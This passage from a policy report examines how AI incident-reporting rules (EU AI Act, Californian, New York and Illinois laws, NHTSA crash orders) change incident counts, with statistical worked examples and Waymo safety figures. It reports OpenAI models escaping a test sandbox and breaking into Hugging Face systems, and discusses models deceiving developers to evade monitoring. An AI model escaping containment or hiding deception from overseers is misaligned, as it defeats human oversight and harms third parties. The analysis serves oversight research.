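The effect on Article 73 is less clear. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the reporting duty may have started in August 2026 as planned. But Section 1 contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which providers would have to report anything. The duty will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

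The count will therefore change mainly because of the definition. It will start close to zero, jump when stand-alone systems come under the rules, and jump again eight months later when products do, even if AI causes harm no more often than before. The reporting probability, p, should also rise as providers set up ways to learn of incidents. The harm rate, h, may fall, because the Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems start on the same dates. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a delay between fuller reporting and prevention. Exposure could also change if some providers redesign their products to stay out of the high-risk categories.

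Reports under Article 73 will also leave out much of the physical harm that high-risk AI causes. If the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, providers report only breaches of fundamental rights under the article. The same limit applies to many stand-alone systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A patient's death could therefore be recorded as a medical-device incident without being included in the AI count.

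The threshold for reporting a breach of rights is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, providers would report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas. The number of reports would not measure the number of victims or the severity of the harm, because one report could cover thousands of rejected applicants and another a single death.

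The EU's other duty, in Article 55, covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. Providers must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* adds that deadlines vary with severity. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make providers more willing to report, raising p.

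The Code of Practice that accompanies these duties calls for providers to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the results. For Article 55, exposure is likely to matter at least as much as p, because use of general-purpose models is growing quickly and there is no public figure for use to match the reports sent to the AI Office. The EU also doesn't require these reports to be combined with those under Article 73.

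### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

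Very few incidents will meet this definition, so chance alone could change the count a lot. If two reportable incidents occur in an average year, about one year in seven will have none. A year with no reports would be compatible with a true average of up to 3 incidents a year if developers reported every incident, or up to 10 if they reported 30% of them.

Because mass casualties are rare, many of the reports may concern deception. For these reports, p depends on whether the developer detects its own model's deception, so a completely successful deception will not be recorded. The laws will probably change p and how developers interpret the definition more visibly than they change h.

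California's count could also change with the number of reports the state reviews. Under the text of SB 53, reproduced by the legal site CounselStack, the annual summary will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has reviewed since the previous summary. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that both groups can file through the same confidential portal. If the office hired more reviewers, the count could rise even if the number of incidents and reports stayed the same. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the first summary for 1 January 2027.

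California may also let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, even one that does not require them to report to the state. If the state approved such a standard, its count of reported incidents could fall to zero while incidents continued. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also allows for federal standards, but it requires developers who use them to send the state copies of their reports.

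New York's final version of the RAISE Act became law in March 2026. The legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. California's runs from the discovery of an incident, whereas New York's can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York should therefore have a higher p, but also more records of events that turn out not to qualify, so the two states could publish different counts for the same developers in the same year.

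The newest law is Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill that passed the state senate, requires large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Auditors could in principle measure p by searching for unreported incidents, but the audit in that version covers the section on developers' safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. Auditors would check whether a developer has a process for identifying incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them.

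In the Illinois bill, a model counts as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. A developer that learned to build an equally capable model with less computing could stop reporting incidents without becoming any safer, like factories that dropped below the threshold for reporting toxic chemicals. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

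### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It also informed the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

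In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that any American state law could have required a report of the incident. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The incident happened during an evaluation, though not one designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet.

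An incident has to satisfy all three conditions, so small differences in interpretation compound. If lawyers judge each condition to be met in 60% of similar incidents, independently of the others, 22% of the incidents are reportable. If they become more generous and judge each to be met in 80%, 51% are reportable. The count would more than double without any change in the law, in the models or in how carefully developers look for incidents. In the accounting identity this would be a change in p, since developers would recognise more incidents as reportable, but in practice it is very close to a change in the definition.

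The EU's definition is broader because it includes serious harm to property and doesn't require deception or catastrophic risk. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026), is that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, incidents during internal tests could be left out of the EU count, however often they happen. That would be a serious gap because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

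The Commission has since looked beyond the single event, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, another developer that had disclosed a similar incident, how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Such investigations could lead other developers to report more, to show good faith, or to describe borderline events more cautiously so that fewer qualify for reporting.

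The public knows about the incident because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and both companies chose to talk about it. Outsiders cannot request any report that OpenAI may have filed in California, because the state exempts incident reports from its public records law. They may also be unable to recognise the incident in the January summary, which will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

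### Why public databases are a poor baseline

Without official counts from before the rules, evaluators may want to use public databases instead. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of alleged harms and near harms, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD's) AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects incidents from the news. For databases like these, p is roughly the chance that a journalist covers an incident and an editor, volunteer or computer program then adds it.

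Some incidents are much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harms. Counts also depend on volunteers' enthusiasm. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. A successful recruitment drive would therefore raise the count even if harm had not increased.

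In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the database's self-driving vehicle incidents with the collisions that companies testing such vehicles must report to California. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.12 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it to 0.20 at most. The correlation is low partly because the database includes incidents outside California and some involving driver-assistance systems. The database also never had more than four of these incidents in a month, so chance would weaken any correlation. Even so, it would have been almost useless for predicting whether California had many collisions in a given month.

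Duplicate coverage can also distort the counts. The study's 75 vehicle incidents had generated 565 media reports, or 7.5 each, while its 296 deepfake incidents had generated 1,114, or 3.8 each. Editors try to group reports about the same incident, but an analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would give the average vehicle incident about twice the weight of the average deepfake incident. If the editors failed to notice that two articles described the same event, they would record it twice, so heavier coverage would inflate the incident count as well.

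Entries that combine many cases distort counts even more. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individuals who had died. Of the 2025 entries, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

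| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Database entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harms that the entries describe | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |

Their estimate of the true number of such conversations rose by only two thirds over the same period. A few composite entries account for nearly all of the growth in the last row. The underlying question, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem, is whether one model harming many people counts as one incident or many.

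The rules also affect the databases. If a law makes developers disclose more, journalists will have more to write about, and the databases will grow too. An evaluator who compared the two sources might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Testing policy events against press coverage

Abraham and colleagues also examined whether policies and other major events had changed the number of incidents. For vehicles, they chose 17 events between 2016 and 2023, including fatal crashes, new government policies and companies' decisions to suspend testing. They standardised the monthly incident counts, expressing them in units of the series' usual variation, and compared the average in the six months before each event with the average in the six months after. They adjusted the results for the number of tests.

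None of the 17 comparisons was statistically significant, and nearly half went in the opposite direction from what the team had expected. Four of the eight events expected to reduce incidents preceded an increase, and four of the nine expected to increase them preceded a decrease. Uber's fatal crash in March 2018 and its suspension of testing later that month necessarily had the same before-and-after result, so the test could not distinguish the accident from the response to it.

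This is weak evidence that the events had no effect. The database averaged about 3.5 vehicle incidents every six months. Even if four incidents had occurred before an event and none after it, chance alone would produce a split that favourable about one time in sixteen, so one such result in 17 tests would not be surprising.

Such a test can give the wrong answer. In October 2023, the driverless taxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions dropped almost to zero, but the suspension attracted heavy press coverage, and incidents in the database rose by 0.37 standard units. An evaluator using only the database might have concluded that the suspension had made the cars more dangerous.

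For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues examined 22 events using a shorter window of three months on either side. They adjusted the counts for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake", and for the availability of software, measured by how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked eight popular tools. They also grouped policies into four waves and tested these with six-month windows.

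| Event or wave | Date | Change in adjusted score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | Yes |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | Yes |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | No |
| Wave of early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00 | Yes |
| Wave of standards and the proposed AI Act | January 2022 | +1.12 | Yes |
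| Wave of global governance | October 2023 | +0.26 | No |
| Wave of platform labelling | March 2024 | −0.16 | No |

The data barely support Abraham and colleagues' interpretation of TikTok's result, which is that platforms can reduce the risk while broad international policies can't reach anonymous users. They may be right, but in 2020 the database was adding only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, fewer than one per three-month window on average, so a single news story could determine whether a policy appeared to succeed or fail. The increases after the first two waves are also weak evidence that the policies backfired because, as the paper acknowledges, deepfakes were already becoming more common.

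Adjusting for Google searches doesn't solve the problem of press coverage. People search for deepfakes when newspapers write about them, but also when deepfakes are hurting more people, so the adjustment can remove a real increase in harm along with the effect of publicity. Hospital scan rates created the same difficulty for blood clots. The measure of exposure is also uncertain, because it relies on bookmarks and nobody knows how closely bookmarking a tool is related to using it. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, yet the adjusted score was close to its long-run average because bookmarks had also risen.

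A policy is itself news, so it can change coverage while also changing behaviour, and the database contains no information that could separate the two effects. Abraham and colleagues describe their results as temporal associations and caution that the database reflects patterns of reporting rather than true incident rates.

### Developers are getting better at detecting incidents

Even reports straight from developers will not have a stable p, because developers are changing how they look for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring. Fast filters check what users type and what the model produces, slower programs re-examine suspicious conversations, and others periodically search stored logs for patterns the filters missed.

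These monitors still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the known incidents and automated monitors found the rest. Many of these incidents were presumably technical faults that hurt nobody, but the figures show how much an improvement in monitoring could affect a count. Out of 1,000 known incidents, monitors would have found 617. If an upgrade doubled that number by revealing incidents that had gone unnoticed, the total would rise by 62% with no change in harm.

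Monitoring improves p only if staff check the alerts, and they may miss real incidents if the system produces more alerts than they can handle. Some harm also occurs where the developer can't see it, such as in another company's app or in a user's life after a conversation ends. Developers learn of these cases only if somebody tells them.

Deception is the hardest case because p depends on the model as well as the monitor. If a newer model were better at hiding its deception, reports could fall while deception became more common. The laws also give developers a reason not to search thoroughly. California's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that checks fewer logs will discover fewer incidents.

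## What does mandatory crash reporting for automated vehicles show?

Since 29 June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. This AI reporting mandate therefore has about five years of records. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

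The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some places and conditions, and include prototypes with a safety driver on board. Level 2 driver assistance controls both steering and speed, but a human has to pay attention throughout. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, crashes would go unreported when the system handed control back just before impact.

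### How the amendments changed the count

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original within weeks, without changing its substance. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report every crash, however minor, that they learned of involving an automated vehicle on a public road, but only the more serious crashes of Level 2 vehicles. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed these duties from 16 June 2025.

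| | Second amendment | Third amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | All | Only those with property damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Level 2 crashes after which a vehicle needs towing | Reportable | Reportable only for another reason, such as an airbag deployment |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Any involvement triggers an urgent report | Only a strike does |
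| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports the crash | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| A month with nothing to report | The company files a report confirming this | No report |

Each of these changes reduces the number of reports, or the number of urgent ones, without making cars safer. The old order required about 114 companies to file every month, even if they had no crashes to report, which could have produced up to 1,368 empty submissions a year. Duplicate reports were also common enough to cause confusion. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a vehicle's manufacturer, its operator and the developer of its software could all have to report the same crash.

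The damage threshold also changes the mix of reported crashes, because it mainly removes bumps in which another vehicle hits the automated one. For example, suppose the automated vehicle caused the impact in 30 of 100 minor crashes and another vehicle did in the other 70. If 40 of those 70 did less than $1,000 of damage, only 60 crashes remain reportable, and the automated vehicle's share rises from 30% to 50%. A reader who missed the amendment might conclude that the software had become more aggressive.

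In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form and planned to make it a permanent regulation. The third amendment runs until April 2028. Federal agencies also need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information, and NHTSA was asking the office to reinstate a three-year approval it had received in March 2023. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, so an evaluator should check whether any company reported less during the spring of 2026.

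### Building a comparable series

Under the current definition, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated vehicles and 3,704 of crashes involving Level 2 vehicles. It made these forecasts to estimate paperwork, although it considers the Level 2 figure consistent with the reports received so far. Its total of 9,574 yearly "responses" also includes 445 updates to earlier reports. These figures are not comparable with the total submissions from any year before June 2025.

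An evaluator can remove crashes from the older records but can't recover those that companies no longer report, so they have to apply the narrower definition to both periods. NHTSA's files include an identifier that links reports of the same incident, so the evaluator can merge duplicates and keep the latest version of each report. After discarding the empty monthly reports, the evaluator would drop Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing or because they involved a cyclist who wasn't hit.

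For automated vehicles, the difficult cases are minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. These qualify today only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and the old rules gave companies no reason to estimate damage. When the description of a crash does not show whether it would qualify, the evaluator can calculate the total both with and without that crash.

Suppose companies filed 1,000 reports on automated vehicles in the last year of the old rules, and merging duplicates leaves 850 crashes. Of these, 650 would qualify under the new rules whatever the damage. In the other 200, another vehicle hit the automated one, and these would qualify only if the damage was above $1,000. It was clearly above that in 80 crashes, clearly below it in 50 and uncertain in 70, so the comparable total is between 730 and 800. If companies report 790 crashes the following year, the apparent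 change is a 21% fall, but the change on a comparable basis is between −1% and +8%.

The public files give the month of a crash but not the day, so June 2025 mixes both definitions and is best left out. A crash in May would also fall under the new rules if the manufacturer first heard about it in August. Companies have sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. The corrections could move crashes from one series to the other without changing the total.

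### Why some manufacturers report more crashes

A company has to report only the crashes it learns of. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Private owners drive most Level 2 cars, and a manufacturer whose cars don't transmit crash data may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on.

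For these reports, the reporting probability, p, is the chance that the manufacturer learns of a crash multiplied by the chance that it then reports it. The order's penalties, up to $27,874 per violation per day, affect only the second factor. If two manufacturers each have 1,000 qualifying crashes, and one learns of 90% through transmitted data while the other learns of 20% through complaints, they will report 900 and 200 even if both fully obey the order. The second manufacturer could raise its reports 4.5-fold by installing better equipment. This is the same surveillance bias as in hospitals that scan more patients for blood clots.

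Operators of automated taxis watch their fleets closely, so their p is probably near 1 for any serious crash. Nobody has published a good estimate of p for Level 2 cars. NHTSA checks companies' reporting against police reports, press reports and consumer complaints. Matching those sources to the companies' reports could provide a capture–recapture estimate of p, but it would probably be too high because dramatic crashes are more likely to appear in all of them.

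The count can also include mistakes, because companies must report alleged crashes within days, before they have verified the facts. NHTSA prefers early reports because the evidence is still fresh. Several organisations that commented on the order in 2026, among them the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and Consumer Reports, raised concerns about the public data, including how anyone could verify that it was accurate and complete. NHTSA replied that further verification would delay reports and make them more expensive.

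The data also don't show how much the vehicles are driven, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many they have on the road or how far they travel. Some commenters asked for mileage, but the agency refused because it sees the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is reasonable for an investigator, who can learn a lot from one strange crash. But without those figures, the forecast of 5,425 reports for automated vehicles and 3,704 for Level 2 vehicles can't show which is safer, since Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and companies do not have to report their minor crashes.

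### Collisions and miles in California

Companies that test automated vehicles in California must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous miles every year, so the state collects both numbers needed to calculate a crash rate. The collision reports correlated only weakly (0.123) with the press-based AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues say this comparison covers 85 months, but their dates cover 74.

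They also sorted the months of each series into phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and recent trend of incidents. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, which the method puts in a separate phase, while California recorded at least one collision every month. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, which is still too few for a regulator to rely on the press when official reports are missing.

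Mileage data were available only from December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, the monthly number of incidents was almost flat, while incidents per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p-value = 0.274). If the rate had no trend, a slope at least that steep would occur about 27% of the time. The margin of error runs from a monthly fall of roughly 0.065 to a rise of 0.019.

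This calculation also appears to use incidents from the press database rather than the collisions reported to the state. If so, a falling rate could mean that journalists lost interest in minor crashes as automated cars became familiar.

### Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers

A crash rate per mile is more informative when compared with the rate for human drivers, but the two rates usually come from different kinds of records. An automated taxi's operator knows about nearly every scrape. Statistics on human drivers depend largely on police reports, and drivers often settle minor crashes without calling the police. If automated vehicles and human drivers each had 10 minor crashes per million miles, and the records included all of the automated vehicles' crashes but only 40% of the human drivers', automated vehicles would appear to have 2.5 times as many.

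Researchers can correct for this by dividing the police-recorded rate by an estimate of the share of crashes that police record, but the result depends heavily on that estimate. In the example, police recorded 4 human crashes per million miles. If police record between 30% and 50% of crashes, the true human rate is between 8 and 13.3. Automated vehicles with 9 crashes per million miles could then crash about a third less often than human drivers or an eighth more often.

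Comparisons of severe outcomes depend much less on this correction. An airbag deploys because of the force of a crash, whatever the drivers do afterwards, and a crash that sets one off or seriously injures somebody is hard to settle privately. These are therefore reasonable outcomes to use when comparing human and automated driving. A study of injuries of any severity still needs some correction, but a large difference can remain even if the correction is wrong. If analysts had wrongly increased the human injury rate by half, for example, an apparent reduction of 82% would really be 73%.

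Few automated-vehicle companies, however, have driven enough miles to draw conclusions from such rare crashes.

### Waymo's results

Waymo, Alphabet's automated-taxi company, publishes the most extensive figures. It counts only miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the cities where it operates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million such miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

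Waymo reports the reduction in crashes as both a percentage and a number. Those two figures are enough to estimate how many crashes its cars had and how many the human benchmark predicted. The last column gives a 95% range that accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treats the benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
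| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 78 | 435 | 82% | 78–86% |

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges because the benchmark is an estimate and may not match the conditions in which Waymo's cars drive. Waymo (2026) found an 82% reduction in crashes with any reported injury over the more than 220 million miles driven through the end of March.

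These analyses are the company's own, as is the paper behind its method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in a journal, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. It found no type in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers, and it found significant reductions in several, including injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The analysis could have missed a real disadvantage in a type with very few crashes, but the overall reduction doesn't depend on any such type.

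Waymo also chooses which outcomes to display. In June 2025, four days before the third amendment took effect, Waymo (2025) refocused its public data on serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any severity, saying that these measure safety directly. Serious injuries and airbag deployments are good choices for comparing years, because crashes with these outcomes remained reportable.

The new rules are more likely to affect the figure for any injury. A crash in which another car bumps a taxi and a passenger has a sore neck is no longer reportable if the damage is below $1,000 and nobody goes to hospital. Waymo takes its crash data from the federal reports, so the rule change alone could slightly lower its injury count, unless the company keeps reporting such crashes voluntarily. The effect is probably small compared with 82%, but analysts comparing 2024 with 2026 should allow for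 it.

Quartz (2026) reports a broader objection from outside analysts, who point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore can't support claims about motorways, rural roads or snow unless many of the cars drive in those conditions. Quartz also overstates how close the comparison is when it says the humans drove "identical routes", since Waymo refers only to human drivers in the same areas. Some streets in an area can be much more dangerous than others, and a company that decides where and when its cars go might favour the safer ones.

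The analysts also note that catastrophic crashes are rare. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these roads, we would expect them to have fewer than three in 271 million miles. A company whose vehicles were no safer than human drivers would still have about a one in fifteen chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance, so the evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on airbags.

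A fair reading is that Waymo's cars, where they operate, have far fewer injury and airbag crashes per mile than the average human driver. The benchmark would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold to account for the whole difference in airbag crashes. The finding does not extend to Level 2 cars or to other companies, whose software and safety records may be quite different. The average human driver is also a fairly modest standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers.

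### Insurance claims as another measure

Insurance claims offer a way around police under-reporting. Someone who is injured or whose car is damaged can claim against either a human driver or a taxi company, so both appear in the same type of record, and NHTSA's definition of a reportable crash does not affect that record. Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on research into Waymo's safety, but its involvement means the research is not fully independent.

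A liability claim normally alleges that the insured driver was at fault, so if another car hits a taxi from behind, there may be no claim against the taxi's operator. Claims are therefore a useful complement to Waymo's figures, which count crashes regardless of fault, but a poor substitute for them.

Victims may also be more or less likely to claim after a crash with an automated vehicle than after one with a human driver. They might be readier to claim against a rich company than against a neighbour, or less ready if the company's cameras recorded the whole event. Suppose an automated fleet has 80% fewer claims per mile than human drivers. If its victims are 20% more likely to claim, it has 83% fewer of the crashes that could lead to a claim, but if they are half as likely to claim, it has only 60% fewer. A company might also pay some victims directly, without involving an insurer, and analysts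 would miss those cases unless they obtained the company's payment records.

### Why the results do not show that the order worked

Comparing Waymo with human drivers does not show the effect of NHTSA's reporting order, because that would require comparing automated driving with and without the order. Waymo's cars might have been just as safe without it, since the company had other reasons to avoid crashes, including lawsuits, permits and its reputation.

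The crash reports can't supply the missing comparison. NHTSA says the timely crash notifications it received before June 2021 were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers, so no equivalent series exists for earlier years. The order applied nationwide, so no state could serve as a control group. Waymo's software and the areas it served also changed greatly while the order was in force, and either change could have altered its crash rate.

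The order could still have prevented crashes. NHTSA checks the reports for signs of defects and can open an investigation and seek a recall. It says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. To estimate the benefit, an evaluator would have to trace particular defects from report to repair and work out how many crashes each repair prevented.

The order has more clearly improved measurement. Waymo's downloadable files list its crashes with their NHTSA identifiers, so outsiders can compare them with the federal records, but outsiders have no equivalent federal record of its mileage. The regulatory agenda that OMB publishes includes a separate NHTSA plan to identify metrics for tracking the safety outcomes of automated driving. If NHTSA requires companies to report mileage as one of those metrics, analysts will be able to calculate crash rates for companies that currently publish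 none.

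## Which evaluation designs fit which AI rules?

Analysts can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because Waymo publishes its mileage and people drive in the same cities. Most AI rules cover systems with no public measure of use and no human benchmark, so evaluators will need other designs. The choice depends mainly on how common the harm is and whether anyone outside the AI industry already records it.

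### High-risk systems in hospitals, hiring and credit

A conventional comparison is most likely to work for the EU's high-risk rules. Many hospitals, employers and lenders use AI, and they already keep patient, applicant and borrower records that don't depend on Article 73, the AI Act's reporting duty. Reports under Article 73 can't serve as the outcome, because there are none from before the duty.

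For software that reads scans, reviewers could search patients' notes for tumours that doctors found late but that were visible on an earlier scan. In credit, an evaluator could use lenders' files to compare approval rates for applicants with similar incomes and repayment histories. Hiring is harder to evaluate because an employer seldom learns that it rejected the best candidate. Researchers can instead send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare how often each version gets an interview. This comparison measures the harm itself, whereas a seeded test of reporting measures only p.

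Such a test has to be large. Suppose 12% of one group and 9% of the other get interviews, and a rule halves the gap. Researchers would need about 13,500 pairs of applications before the rule and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Few employers would tolerate that many fake applications, but a regulator with access to the screening software could run the applications through it directly.

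The main evaluation would compare organisations in the EU with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the rules start. The rules start in December 2027 for hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for medical devices. Medical devices would be a weak control group for the eight months in between, because nothing suggests that injuries to patients and unfair rejections of job applicants would follow the same trend.

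The two dates are more useful as a check on timing. If unfair rejections fall after the first date and injuries fall after the second, a new generation of AI models is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have reached both sectors at about the same time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plans a similar evaluation of an Indian data law that also takes effect in stages. It welcomes the staged start but warns that the law is arriving just as generative AI spreads through Indian firms. It therefore proposes comparing Indian firms with firms that have the technology but not the regulation. For the AI Act, the comparison group would be hospitals and employers outside the EU that use the same products.

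But comparing customers who share a product can understate the Act's effect, because foreign customers may receive the same fix. Suppose the Act leads a provider to fix its software, and harm in the EU falls by 20%. If most foreign customers receive the same update and harm there falls by 15%, the comparison will show a reduction of only 6%. An evaluator therefore needs to know which version each customer used and when.

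### Early compliance and exempt systems

Some providers will comply before they have to. If the rules eventually reduce harm by 20%, but half the providers have already made their changes by the start date, harm will fall by only 11% after that date.

An earlier baseline would help, but choosing its date is hard. The postponement appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original start date, so some providers had probably already prepared. A baseline from 2023 would predate most of that preparation, but the AI systems in use then were quite different. The evaluator could calculate the effect from several baselines and ask providers when they made each change.

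The postponing law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also exempts many existing systems. If a provider sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. The wording exempts these systems from the Act generally, so their providers apparently won't have to report incidents either.

Exempting systems launched before the rules start will dilute the measured effect. If the rules cover 30% of the systems in use a year after the start date and reduce harm from those systems by 20%, total harm falls by 6%. The exemption also encourages providers to launch early, since a hiring product first sold in November 2027 is exempt from requirements that would apply to the same product in December. Comparing products launched just before and just after the start date would be misleading, because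 providers with the weakest products have the most to gain from launching early.

Providers might also put off improvements that would end their exemption. The rules could then keep older, more error-prone software in use, and an evaluator who studied only the systems that comply would miss this harm. Comparing whole sectors, including organisations with exempt systems, is safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which gives evaluators a third date to study.

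None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reporting, because the Act's safety requirements start on the same dates. For medical devices, a fall in injuries would more likely come from the safety requirements than from reporting, since Article 73 limits reports about these devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

### Consumer chatbots

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the incident rule most relevant to chatbots, because a single death can count as a serious incident. The American state laws would not normally count one person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot as an incident.

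Public databases contain too few cases to evaluate Article 55. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left only one distinct case for 2024 and three for 2025.

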